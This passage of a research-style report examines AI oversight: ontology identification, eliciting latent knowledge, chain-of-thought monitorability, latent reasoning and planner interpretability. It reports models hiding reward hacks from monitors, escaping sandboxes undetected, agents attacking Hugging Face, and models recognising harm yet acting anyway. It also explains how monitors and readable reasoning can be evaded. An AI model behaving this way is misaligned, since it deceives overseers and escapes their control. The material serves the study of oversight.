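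A hospital robot could have a similar crisis with worse consequences. Suppose its first world model distinguishes only quiet patients from distressed ones, and its cost function favours quiet. A better model later separates quiet patients into those asleep and those losing consciousness. Both groups match the old state "quiet", so a faithful translation of the cost function would favour both. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, but even a perfect version would preserve the mistake in the original cost function.

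The problem remains even when the goal is precise. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers a program with unlimited computing power that should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Its programmers can define this goal exactly, as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four others, whereas "the patient is well" has no definition nearly as clear. But the program still has to find carbon atoms in whatever model it has learned, which may describe nuclei and electrons, or something that no physicist has thought of.

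### The pointers problem

Human world models also make the problem difficult, because people's goals depend on them. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) argues that people value things they infer and can't directly observe. A nurse wants patients to be free of pain, including patients the nurse will never meet, whether or not anyone finds out. In Wentworth's terms, human values are a function of latent variables in human world models. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, those variables correspond to in the real world or in an AI's model.

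A person might care about the happiness of ghosts, but an AI's model of the world, if accurate, would contain no ghosts. Wentworth concludes that the AI has two bad options. If it uses the person's model, its predictions will repeat the person's errors, and if it uses its own, the things the person cares about may not exist in it.

Learning values from people's judgements doesn't avoid this. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low when the pictures include mass graves, but doesn't notice the same atrocity when the pictures leave the graves out. The AI may conclude that people prefer atrocities to stay out of the news. Watching what people do isn't enough either, because someone's choices don't show how much they value the happiness of people those choices can't affect.

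### The diamond vault and the hospital camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turns part of this problem into a concrete test for training methods. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its world model predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the predicted videos, and the planner searches for sequences that people should judge favourably. Some of these sequences stop a thief, but others let the thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. The world model must represent the tampering in some form, since it correctly predicts the false picture.

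The hospital robot could fail in the same way. Suppose it plans a shortcut past bed 12 that would catch the patient's drip line and pull it out. It would then stop beside a half-drawn curtain, where its camera would show only the patient's calm face. Nurses rating the predicted one-minute video would see nothing wrong. The world model would still represent the loose line, because it also has to predict the alarm that sounds later.

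The engineers therefore train a probe, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter, to answer "Is the drip attached?" from the latent state. They train it on cases in which nurses can see the answer. Two different reporters would fit those cases perfectly. A direct translator converts what the world model represents into an answer. A human simulator predicts what a nurse would believe after watching the video.

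| Case | Camera view | Drip attached? | Nurse's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Drip in view, attached | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Drip in view, pulled out | No | No | No | No |
| New plan | Calm face, drip behind curtain | No | Yes | No | Yes |

If the cost function uses the human simulator, it doesn't penalise the planner for taking the short cut. Mistakes in the training data also make training favour the simulator. If the camera misled nurses in 100 of 10,000 labelled cases, the direct translator's answers differ from those 100 labels, while the human simulator's answers match all 10,000.

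Preferring simpler reporters might not help either. A commenter on the forum post *Implications of automated ontology identification* pointed out that a strong preference for simplicity could rule out the direct translator, because it may have to translate from a very large and sophisticated model.

The obvious remedy is for the hospital to send someone to look behind the curtain and to train the reporter on what they find. This should work well for a delivery robot, because a nurse can check most of the facts that matter. But Christiano and colleagues are concerned with systems whose plans are too complicated for any inspection to settle what happened. They also dislike the idea of adding more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it.

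### The hope that concepts are natural

Finding human concepts in a planner would be much easier if every capable learner used the same ones. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that this is largely true. *The Pragmascope Idea*, a forum post, divides it into three claims:

- Parts of the world affect distant parts mainly through a small amount of summary information.
- Many kinds of mind learn to use these summaries, because they are useful for prediction.
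- The summaries match things and concepts that people recognise.

Temperature is a good example. It summarises the motion of an enormous number of molecules and predicts how any two objects will affect each other when they touch. It is useful in both classical and quantum physics, so de Blanc's agent might have got through its crisis if its programmers had attached the goal to temperature rather than atoms.

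Many concepts that matter in a hospital are less like temperature. A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis: project intro* objected that languages, cultures and academic fields divide the world differently, even though human brains are nearly identical. Supporters of the hypothesis have worked through too few examples, according to the forum post *A Test Suite for Concepts* (June 2026). Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that one to ten researchers work on the subject full-time.

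### What different networks have in common

Much of the experimental evidence comes from tests of a related claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, networks trained on different kinds of data converge on one representation of reality as they improve. For each of 1,024 captioned images, the researchers found the image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and the caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, then measured the overlap. Better language models tended to have more overlap with vision models.

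Different text models represent text in similar ways. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that encode a text, without any examples of the same text embedded by both models. They trained the translator to produce embeddings that resemble the target model's own, preserve the relations between texts, and recover the original embedding when translated back. For text like the training data, and models built on different base networks, the correct embedding was the closest match among about 8,000 candidates 82% to 100% of the time. On hospital records, the range was 1% to 60%. An engineer who relied on such a translator to find "in pain" in a robot's model would have the least assurance on material like hospital records, where accuracy would matter most.

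Vision models and language models agree less. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the neighbour test with more candidates. The overlap fell from 13.5% with 1,024 candidates to 0.8% with 15 million, while the overlap between models of the same kind stayed between 35% and 62%. With few candidates, both models can pick another car as the nearest neighbour of a car, but with millions, the vision model picks a car in the same pose and the language model picks a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhoods in proportion to the number of candidates, the overlap stayed stable, so the models share broad categories.

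Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared the similarity scores between models' representations with the scores the same models get when the pairs are shuffled. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, including agreement about how far apart items are, though agreement about which items are neighbours remained. This is a problem for a planner that minimises a distance in latent space, because it depends on those distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue more generally that the hypothesis is a claim about one of the strongest forms of agreement, while the evidence for it measures one of the weakest.

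Some of the newest results are more encouraging. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that with clean, detailed captions the overlap rises above 30%, compared with about 50% for two models of the same kind. Better language models also agreed more with vision models on those captions. Balestriero and LeCun's theorem goes further, covering separate models of images, text or any other observations of the same world. If each model learns from pairs of observations of the same scene, such as two captions of one photograph, then in an idealised setting they all learn the same representation up to a rotation.

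In their experiments, a text model with 109 million parameters reached an overlap of 18.4% with a vision model, against 15.4% for Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger language model. The smaller model did better with far less data, but fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. The theorem also excludes world models that predict the effects of actions, the kind a planner needs. Balestriero and LeCun note that a robot's model might have to differ from a language model because a robot that acts through a camera must keep track of its viewpoint, which no caption determines.

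### From shared structure to a usable pointer

Neighbour tests compare what models represent, but a goal also has to affect what a system does. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) computed the direction in a model's internal state that most increases its tendency to produce each word. They used some words to fit a rotation between two models, then used that rotation to transfer the directions for other words. When they added a transferred direction to one half of a picture, a model trained on both images and text reported the corresponding object only in that half in 92% of tests.

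The effect was much weaker in image classifiers that had never seen text, where a language model's direction had 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction. About two-thirds of that effect was shared with closely related categories, so a broad category such as "dog" may carry over much better than a narrow one such as "spaniel". A nurse has to make a similarly narrow distinction between a sleeping patient and an unconscious one.

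Vision models without an output trained on meaningful categories did not align by this measure. V-JEPA 2's encoder did align with other video models, but only through a classifier trained on labelled actions. A planner would need similar labels, and training on them can produce a human simulator.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that agreement between models doesn't by itself determine what their representations are about. For example, two models trained on hospital ward cameras might agree perfectly on a variable that engineers label "well" but that actually tracks whether the patient looks well on camera. The engineers can tell the two apart only by using cases where a patient looks well but isn't.

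### Whether language models escape the problem

Language models have an advantage here because a developer can write "tell a nurse if a patient is in pain" without knowing where the model represents pain, and can reuse the sentence after the model is retrained. The model already takes the word "pain" as input, and training on human text has linked it to most of what people say about pain. Wentworth also exempts an AI that purely imitates people from the pointers problem, because it mostly faces different difficulties. But current language models have had so much reinforcement learning that they are no longer pure imitators.

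A word also depends on what people usually mean by it, which can be unclear in a new situation. For example, a heavily sedated patient may be calm without being comfortable. Developers have to find out how the model interprets the instruction in such cases.

The choice between a direct translator and a human simulator also remains. Training a language model on what people wrote and what they approved of rewards it for giving the answer a person would give. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that the most common way to find out what a model knows is to ask it in some form, and that nobody can be sure this recovers knowledge that people lack. If the robot's language model detected a tug on the drip line, it could still report that the patient is fine, because a nurse looking at the same picture would say so.

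Developers can test for this by varying whether the drip is attached while keeping the final picture the same. In half the trials, the robot feels the line come loose before the curtain hides it. They ask the model whether the drip is attached and, in separate trials, check whether the robot calls a nurse. If the answer doesn't change with the facts, the model is missing the information or not reporting it. If the answer changes but the robot drives on either way, the word "attached" refers to the right thing, but the model isn't acting on it. The model that attacked a real software project in the UK AI Security Institute's test failed in this second way, since it often recognised the harm when asked.

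If a language model only translates requests for a planner, someone also has to connect phrases such as "in pain" to the planner's latent state, even if the language model understands them perfectly. They then have to check the connection again whenever the world model is retrained.

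## Reading the reasoning: chains of thought and plan traces

An overseer who can't inspect a hospital robot's neural network can still catch a bad decision if the robot shows enough of the reasoning behind it. A language model shows its chain of thought, while a planner can show the futures it compared and the scores it gave them. A person or another AI system can check either record, often before the robot moves.

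### Monitorability and faithfulness

Monitorability is how well an observer can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. This definition follows the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026).

Faithfulness is a different property. A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes the process that led to the answer. Suppose the hospital robot sometimes skips the wristband scan when it is late. If its chain of thought mentions every skipped scan but gives a false excuse, a monitor can still catch the fault, so the chain of thought is monitorable but not faithful. An accurate chain of thought in a private shorthand would be faithful but useless to a monitor that couldn't read it.

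*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes easy ways to measure two parts of monitorability. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is how much of the reasoning needed to reach the answer is written out. Language models and planners have nearly opposite strengths on these two measures.

### Why written reasoning helps an overseer

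*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) was the first joint statement on the subject, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several safety organisations. It gives two reasons to expect a chain of thought to be informative. A model may need to write down its reasoning on hard tasks, and it may do so out of habit on easier ones. The need is a firmer basis for oversight than the habit, which can change.

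The need comes from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer processes each token by passing a vector (a list of numbers) up through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use information about earlier tokens, but only from lower layers, so information always moves upwards. The one way back to the bottom is through the text, when the token chosen at the top becomes the next input. If the stack has *L* layers and the model writes *n* tokens, the longest possible sequence of dependent steps is roughly

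$$L \;\text{ without written reasoning}, \qquad nL \;\text{ with it}$$

A model with 100 layers can therefore carry out at most 100 steps in a row before it has to output a token. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning it can carry out up to 100,000 steps, but any sequence of more than 100 steps has to pass through the text.

This doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text, because a model could in principle use ordinary words with its own meanings. Korbak and colleagues expect today's models to use words much as people do because they were pretrained on human text, so readability also depends on pretraining.

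When developers use reinforcement learning and score only the final result, they put no direct pressure on the reasoning to look good, so it can contain intentions that a model has learned to keep out of its answers. In several experiments, models that were about to cheat wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Written reasoning also helps after something has gone wrong. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford told Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the agents' chains of thought were one of the few sources investigators could use to reconstruct the events.

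Korbak and colleagues warn that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, especially once people trust an agent with drugs or money. They add that even on a hard task, the written reasoning may look harmless while the reasoning that matters stays inside the network. A harmless-looking chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, although an incriminating one is good evidence that something is wrong.

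### How researchers measure it

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, built a set of evaluations at OpenAI that test whether a monitor can draw correct conclusions from a model's reasoning. They use three kinds of test:

- In an intervention test, researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to work out whether the change affected the model's behaviour.
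- In a process test, the monitor has to identify which method the model used to solve a problem.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to detect a property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

The metric multiplies the share of true cases that the monitor flags by the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

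A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that is right 90% of the time on each kind of case scores 0.81. The score depends on both the model and the monitor, so a better monitor can raise it without any change to the model.

On these tests, monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only actions. Leading models were generally monitorable, though not perfectly, and longer chains of thought were usually more informative. A developer could also improve monitorability by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. Ability would stay about the same, but the smaller model would use more compute. In April 2026, OpenAI released most of the test data and the code for the metric (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*).

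### A shrinking advantage

These results described the models of 2025, and later ones are harder to monitor. At OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied two warning signs in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* The first is how much a model can do without written reasoning. The more it can do, the less it needs to write. The second is controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning should contain. Greater controllability makes it harder to depend on the model to reason openly. Neither sign measures monitorability directly.

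They found that ability without written reasoning improves as a model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and it comes straight from the pretraining loss *L*(θ), here for a text of *T* tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L(\theta)/T}$$

A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Developers design pretraining to lower this number, so the process that gives a model its human concepts also reduces its need to write them down. draganover (2026) collected further evidence for the same correlation in the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and urged all leading developers to publish their own figures.

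OpenAI reported in March 2026 that leading models had surprisingly little control over their written reasoning, and that further training after pretraining reduced it. By September, that pattern had reversed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time in chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking and 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the two earlier models tested. Wang, Low and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control.

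AISI has found similar changes in its own tests. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. The Chinese outlet ifeng Tech reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model tested earlier had got beyond problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

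The 40-minute figure may be too high. When AISI made an earlier estimate for Astra, it warned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training. Mathematics is also an imperfect stand-in for the planning that worries overseers. In OpenAI's own tests, a monitor that saw both Astra's reasoning and its actions caught every forbidden side task that was too hard for Astra to do without written reasoning. The need to write out its reasoning still constrains the model, but on fewer tasks than it used to.

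In another of AISI's experiments, researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The developers had switched off its safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. These rates describe what a model can do when told to, and give little idea of how often it would do so unprompted. But they are a warning for any architecture whose reasoning nobody can read, because its overseers would depend heavily on watching its actions.

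OpenAI attributes the decline in Astra's monitorability mainly to the model's greater intelligence, and says that neither the model's architecture nor direct pressure on its reasoning explains the decline. The forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is too large for that explanation and that something in the training probably contributed. OpenAI's explanation is more worrying, because it implies that every sufficiently capable language model will become harder to monitor. If the post is right, developers may be able to find the cause and fix it.

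Rewarding reasoning that looks good can make a model less likely to disclose its reward hacks (ways of cheating to raise its score). Google tried this in a small training run that was not part of any production model, according to a passage from the Gemini 4 Argon safety card that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The model's reasoning failed to mention 11.2% of its reward hacks at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the scoring ignored the reasoning, this share stayed about the same.

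Other training may help. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning *C* carries information about its own output *Y*, given the task *X*:

$$I(C;Y \mid X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(Y \mid X, C)}{p(Y \mid X)}\right]$$

If a robot takes the lift half the time and its reasoning always lets us predict that choice, the reasoning carries one bit of information about it. The method needs no monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn to write reasoning that satisfies one. It improved monitorability in three research models whose earlier training had deliberately made their reasoning less informative, but it may not undo a decline caused by better pretraining.

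Losing readable reasoning may be the main way a new architecture would weaken oversight. In 2025, switching to planners would have given up a record that was usually informative. Given the trends above, language models may expose much less of their reasoning by the time planners can match them as agents, so the loss may be smaller then. The loss would still be substantial today. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* and concluded that the chain of thought was the most informative signal available to monitors.

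### Language models that reason in vectors

Language models could also lose readable reasoning through a change in their own design. Normally, a model converts the vector from its last layer into probabilities for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token and feeds it back in. Coconut, introduced by Hao and colleagues in 2024, skips the conversion and feeds the vector itself back in as the next input. The model can do this several times before it writes an answer.

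Developers have good reason to want this. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has room for 65,536, although a network would use only part of that. The vector can also keep several possible next steps open, whereas a written sentence usually commits to one. In the first experiments, which used the small model GPT-2, Coconut got 97% of the answers right on a logic task that required planning ahead, compared with about 78% for written reasoning. It did worse on school mathematics problems, at 34% against 43%.

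Coconut's training started from written solutions and replaced the steps with vectors in stages. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (Gatmiry, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for written steps by training a model on problems of increasing difficulty and correcting only its answers, leaving it to develop its own intermediate vectors. This method matched or beat methods that need examples of intermediate steps on three toy problems: multi-digit addition, deciding whether two points in a network are connected, and parity (telling whether a count is odd or even). Because the model's vectors were not learned from human explanations, there is less reason to expect them to match human concepts than Coconut's.

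A related design, recurrent depth, sends each token through some of the layers more than once. Geiping and colleagues developed a version of it in 2025, and Korbak and colleagues listed it with Coconut as a threat to monitorability. The effect depends on how many times the layers repeat. A 100-layer model that runs all its layers twice can take 200 consecutive steps between written tokens instead of 100. If the same model used Coconut's method to feed back 1,000 vectors, it could take 100,000 steps without writing a token.

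In September 2026, reports emerged that Astra, a leading model, used recurrent depth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning readable. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI also said that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, though not by design. In AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), the experts interviewed disagreed about whether latent reasoning will take over.

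Like Coconut, a world-model planner computes a vector and feeds it back in to get the next one. Language models that reason in vectors are therefore a partial move towards planners, and oversight would lose some of the same things. But a planner's vectors have known roles, so an engineer knows, for example, that a certain vector is the predicted situation two steps ahead if the robot takes the lift. A vector in Coconut has no assigned role and might hold a fact, a half-finished sum or several rival plans.

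### What a planner exposes instead

For each decision, a planner can keep a plan trace, which is a record of the candidate action sequences, the predicted states and the scores. Suppose the hospital robot again has to choose between the main corridor and the service lift.

A robot run by a language model might write that the lift is better because the corridor gets busy before lunch and patients shouldn't have to dodge a trolley. A nurse can read this in seconds and object if the corridor is closed to patients today. But the explanation may leave out the real cause. Perhaps the corridor doors often jammed in the simulator where the robot trained, so reinforcement learning taught it to take the lift. Engineers could test this by clearing the corridor. If the robot still takes the lift and writes about crowds, crowds were not the reason for its choice.

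The planner's trace for the same decision contains these totals:

| Route | Remaining distance | Closeness to people | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Service lift | 8 | 1 | 9 |

An engineer can see that closeness to people decided the matter, and can work out by how much. If a weight *w* multiplies the closeness cost, the planner prefers the lift whenever

$$5 + 7w > 8 + w \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w > 0.5$$

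Halving the weight would make the two routes tie, and cutting it any further would make the robot choose the corridor. A reader can't do this calculation with a chain of thought, because its sentences have no fixed weight in the model's choice.

The trace is less useful for explaining why the corridor got a 7. The score is computed from a predicted state with perhaps a thousand unlabelled numbers. Those numbers might represent a crowd of patients, or a row of empty wheelchairs that the encoder confuses with people. In the terms used for chains of thought, the plan trace has excellent coverage of the final comparison but poor legibility.

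The plan trace is also very large. A planner that compares 1,000 plans of three steps each, with 1,000 numbers in every predicted state, records 3 million numbers per decision. If it replans every second, it records more than 10 billion numbers an hour. An overseer would need software to pick out the important parts, and would then depend on that selection being right.

Even a full trace contains only the plans that the search considered, so an engineer who asks why the robot didn't wait for the crowd to pass may find no plan that involved waiting. If a learned policy suggested the candidates, the reason waiting was left out lies in that policy's parameters. The trace also ends at the planning horizon, beyond which a planner like LeCun's relies on a critic that reduces the whole future to one number.

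Planners have an advantage for monitoring because their planned actions are often readable even when the predicted states aren't. A monitor can see that the robot plans to enter the lift, leave on the third floor and open drawer 2, and can stop it before the first step. A monitor that sees only past actions gets no such warning. But the robot replans after each step and may change its next actions, so approving a whole plan shouldn't count as approving every action that follows.

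Ordinary software writes the trace, so the planner cannot tailor the wording to a reader. This removes one worry about chains of thought, provided that nobody rewards the planner for traces that look good. If engineers penalised plans that alarm a monitor, the search would favour plans that the monitor misjudges, much as Google's model learned to mention fewer of its hacks.

### Turning predicted states into video or text

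Engineers could make a trace more legible by training a decoder, a network that turns latent states back into pictures. For the corridor, the decoder would ideally show patients at the second step, and a nurse could confirm that they are people and not wheelchairs. A system that already predicts video needs no extra decoder, but MuZero's latent state may not contain enough information to redraw the board.

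A decoder can produce a clear picture that leaves out something important. Decoders are often trained to reduce the squared difference between their picture and the real one. If a drip line covers 200 of the 250,000 pixels in a camera image, it makes up only 0.08% of the picture, so a decoder that never draws it loses very little accuracy.

Uncertain events are a further difficulty. The best picture by squared error is the average of all the pictures *x* that are possible given the latent state *z*:

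$$D^*(z) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid z]$$

If a predicted state leaves a 5% chance that a patient falls, the best single picture of that state is a blend of 95% standing patient and 5% fallen patient. A nurse would see someone standing, with a faint smudge on the floor. A decoder that generates one sharp future at a time avoids the smudge, but shows the fall in only one of every 20 pictures on average. The nurse would need to look at 59 pictures for a 95% chance of seeing the fall at least once.

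The latent state may also lack the fact in question, because world models of the kind AMI Labs proposes are designed to ignore unpredictable details. If it omits whether a patient's drip is attached, a decoder trained on ward images would draw an attached drip, because most drips in those images are attached. The picture would look like a prediction about this patient, but that detail would be based on other patients. A more powerful decoder makes this harder to notice because its pictures look more realistic.

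The picture can also differ from what determined the choice. The decoder and the cost function are separate networks that read the same latent numbers, and they may rely on different ones. Engineers can check for this by looking for a small change δ to the latent state that leaves the picture alone but moves the cost:

$$D(z+\delta) \approx D(z), \qquad |c(z+\delta) - c(z)| \;\text{ large}$$

If such a change exists, two futures that look identical to a nurse can get very different scores, and no amount of watching the video would explain the robot's preference. (Engineers could also study the latent numbers directly, without a decoder.)

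Text is quicker to check than video. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a second model to translate a system's less readable reasoning into text that a monitor can use. The proposal concerns language models, but engineers could also apply it to plan traces. The robot's log would then read "corridor rejected because of four patients near the physiotherapy room". The translator would omit some information. If it learned from captions that people wrote, it would tend to mention what people usually notice. A translator built on a language model might also give a sensible reason for a choice when the real reason was strange.

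OpenAI's intervention test could show how useful such translations are. Engineers could replace the patients in a simulated corridor with empty wheelchairs, run the planner again, and ask a monitor that reads only the translated trace whether the change affected the route. Scoring the monitor with the test's metric would let researchers compare planners and language models of equal ability on the same tasks.

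A delivery robot would probably do fairly well on this test, because most of what it needs to avoid is visible and has a location. Agents that handle money, records or computer systems would be harder cases. A video can show a trolley touching a bed, but a patient who has agreed to a treatment looks the same as one who has not.

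## Looking inside a planner

A plan trace records that the main corridor got a 7 for closeness to people, but the reason for that score is inside the networks that encoded the scene and predicted what would follow. Interpretability researchers look for such reasons in a network's internal numbers. A planner might seem easier to study than a language model because it predicts, judges and searches with separate components, while a language model does everything in one large network.

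The argument depends on three assumptions:

1. Training keeps the components separate, so that the world model does all the predicting and the value estimate does all the judging.
2. People can work out what each component represents.
3. Once people understand the components, they also know what the system is aiming for.

If all three were true, an engineer could explain the 7 by finding out what the world model represents in the corridor and then checking how the cost function scores it.

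### Whether training keeps the parts separate

World Models, an early system that David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built in 2018, came close to this ideal. It had a vision network, a memory network and a small controller, each trained in a separate stage. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the design behind the Dreamer family merged these stages into a single jointly trained network.

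Training a planner's components together makes their jobs less separate. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) notes that in Dreamer, the errors of every component help shape the shared latent state. If engineers trained a hospital robot this way and rewarded fast deliveries, the rewards would affect how the robot represents the ward as well as how it scores a plan.

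Developers can prevent this. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes versions of Dreamer in which task rewards train a reward predictor and a policy without changing the world model. But when the same systems adapt to a new task, the rewards do update the world model. So keeping the world model separate from rewards depends on how developers train the system, and later training can end that separation.

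Components with different names can also end up sharing a job. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three systems on simple control tasks. They compared the latent state ẑ that each world model predicted *H* steps ahead with the state *z* that its encoder produced when those steps really happened:

$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = R^2(z_H, \hat z_H)$$

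*R*² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 100% is perfect. In one task, the system has to swing a pole upright on a moving cart. One version of a planner called TD-MPC2 received the exact state of the cart and pole. Its predictions scored 83% at 30 steps, and it earned a reward of 878. Another version, which received a single camera frame and the true speeds, earned 865 even though its predictions scored only 5%.

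Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks may have learned to do some of the prediction. If so, an engineer who studied only the world model would learn little about how this system balances a pole. The third system, LeWM, learns its world model first and adds a planner afterwards, so no other network can make up for bad predictions. It scored 757 when given the exact state but only 151 when given camera images. In these tests, strictly separating the components made the world model's faults easy to notice, but it also made those faults hurt performance much more. Developers who care mainly about performance will be tempted to let the components compensate for each other's errors.

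### Human concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero, the forerunner of MuZero, searches through future chess positions using the real rules and a network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. It learned by playing against itself, so any human concepts in its network can't have come from human games.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts with probes. Each probe tried to predict one concept *c* from the 16,384 numbers *z* in one layer of the network:

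$$c \approx w \cdot z + b$$

Training adjusted the weights *w* and the constant *b*, with a penalty that kept most of the weights at zero. The concepts included the quantities that the chess program Stockfish uses to evaluate a position, such as king safety and mobility. They also included 116 others, such as whether a piece is pinned. McGrath and colleagues trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions.

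A probe can succeed because a concept is obvious from the board, so McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the raw board. Many concepts were easier to predict from the internal layers, which suggests that the network computes them. The predictions were imperfect, and they show only that the concepts correlate with the network's internal activations, not that AlphaZero uses the concepts to choose moves.

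The study also shows why knowing a system's final goal explains so little. We know AlphaZero is trying to win, but we also need to know what it treats as progress towards winning. McGrath and colleagues used human chess concepts to predict its value estimate at different points in training. Early on, the estimate depended mostly on the pieces each side had left, and king safety and mobility became important only later. A hospital robot's learned critic would contain similar judgements about progress, and an engineer would have to find them even if the cost function were public.

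### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes find only the concepts that researchers think of looking for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for concepts that human players lack. Their method made use of AlphaZero's separate search, which records the sequence of moves it preferred and the sequences it rejected. They looked for a direction *v* in the network's internal state that was stronger along the preferred sequence (*z*⁺) than along the rejected ones (*z*⁻), using as few of the network's numbers as possible:

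$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \cdot z^+ \ge v \cdot z^-$$

The researchers kept the directions that helped another AI system choose the same moves as AlphaZero and that contained information missing from human games. To check the method, they applied it to known chess themes and strengthened the resulting directions inside AlphaZero. AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on those themes, so the directions affected its play.

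Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the new concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved fresh puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages are 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 after. The smallest gain was a single puzzle. Nobody took the second test without the lesson, so practice or easier puzzles could explain part of the improvement. The teaching didn't seem to work at all for one concept, playing for space while a pawn down. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle on it but missed the move in a later one.

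The result is still encouraging for oversight, because it suggests that people can learn some of what a superhuman planner knows. It also supports the case for separate parts, because the comparisons came from the record of rejected moves. But the students were among the best players in the world, and each puzzle came with AlphaZero's answer. Hospital staff learning a robot's concept of a risky corridor would also need to know whether the concept was any good.

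### Planning where nobody built a planner

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, has a policy network meant only to suggest good moves before the search begins. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues studied this network with the search switched off. They replaced the network's internal numbers for one square with numbers from a slightly different position, and measured how much this changed its choice of move. The effect was unusually large for squares involved in moves it would make later. A simple probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela identified a single best line. The network was therefore doing some lookahead itself, without the search.

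Sokoban provides a clearer case. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind trained a network to play it by ordinary reinforcement learning, without a world model or a search procedure. The network solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving.

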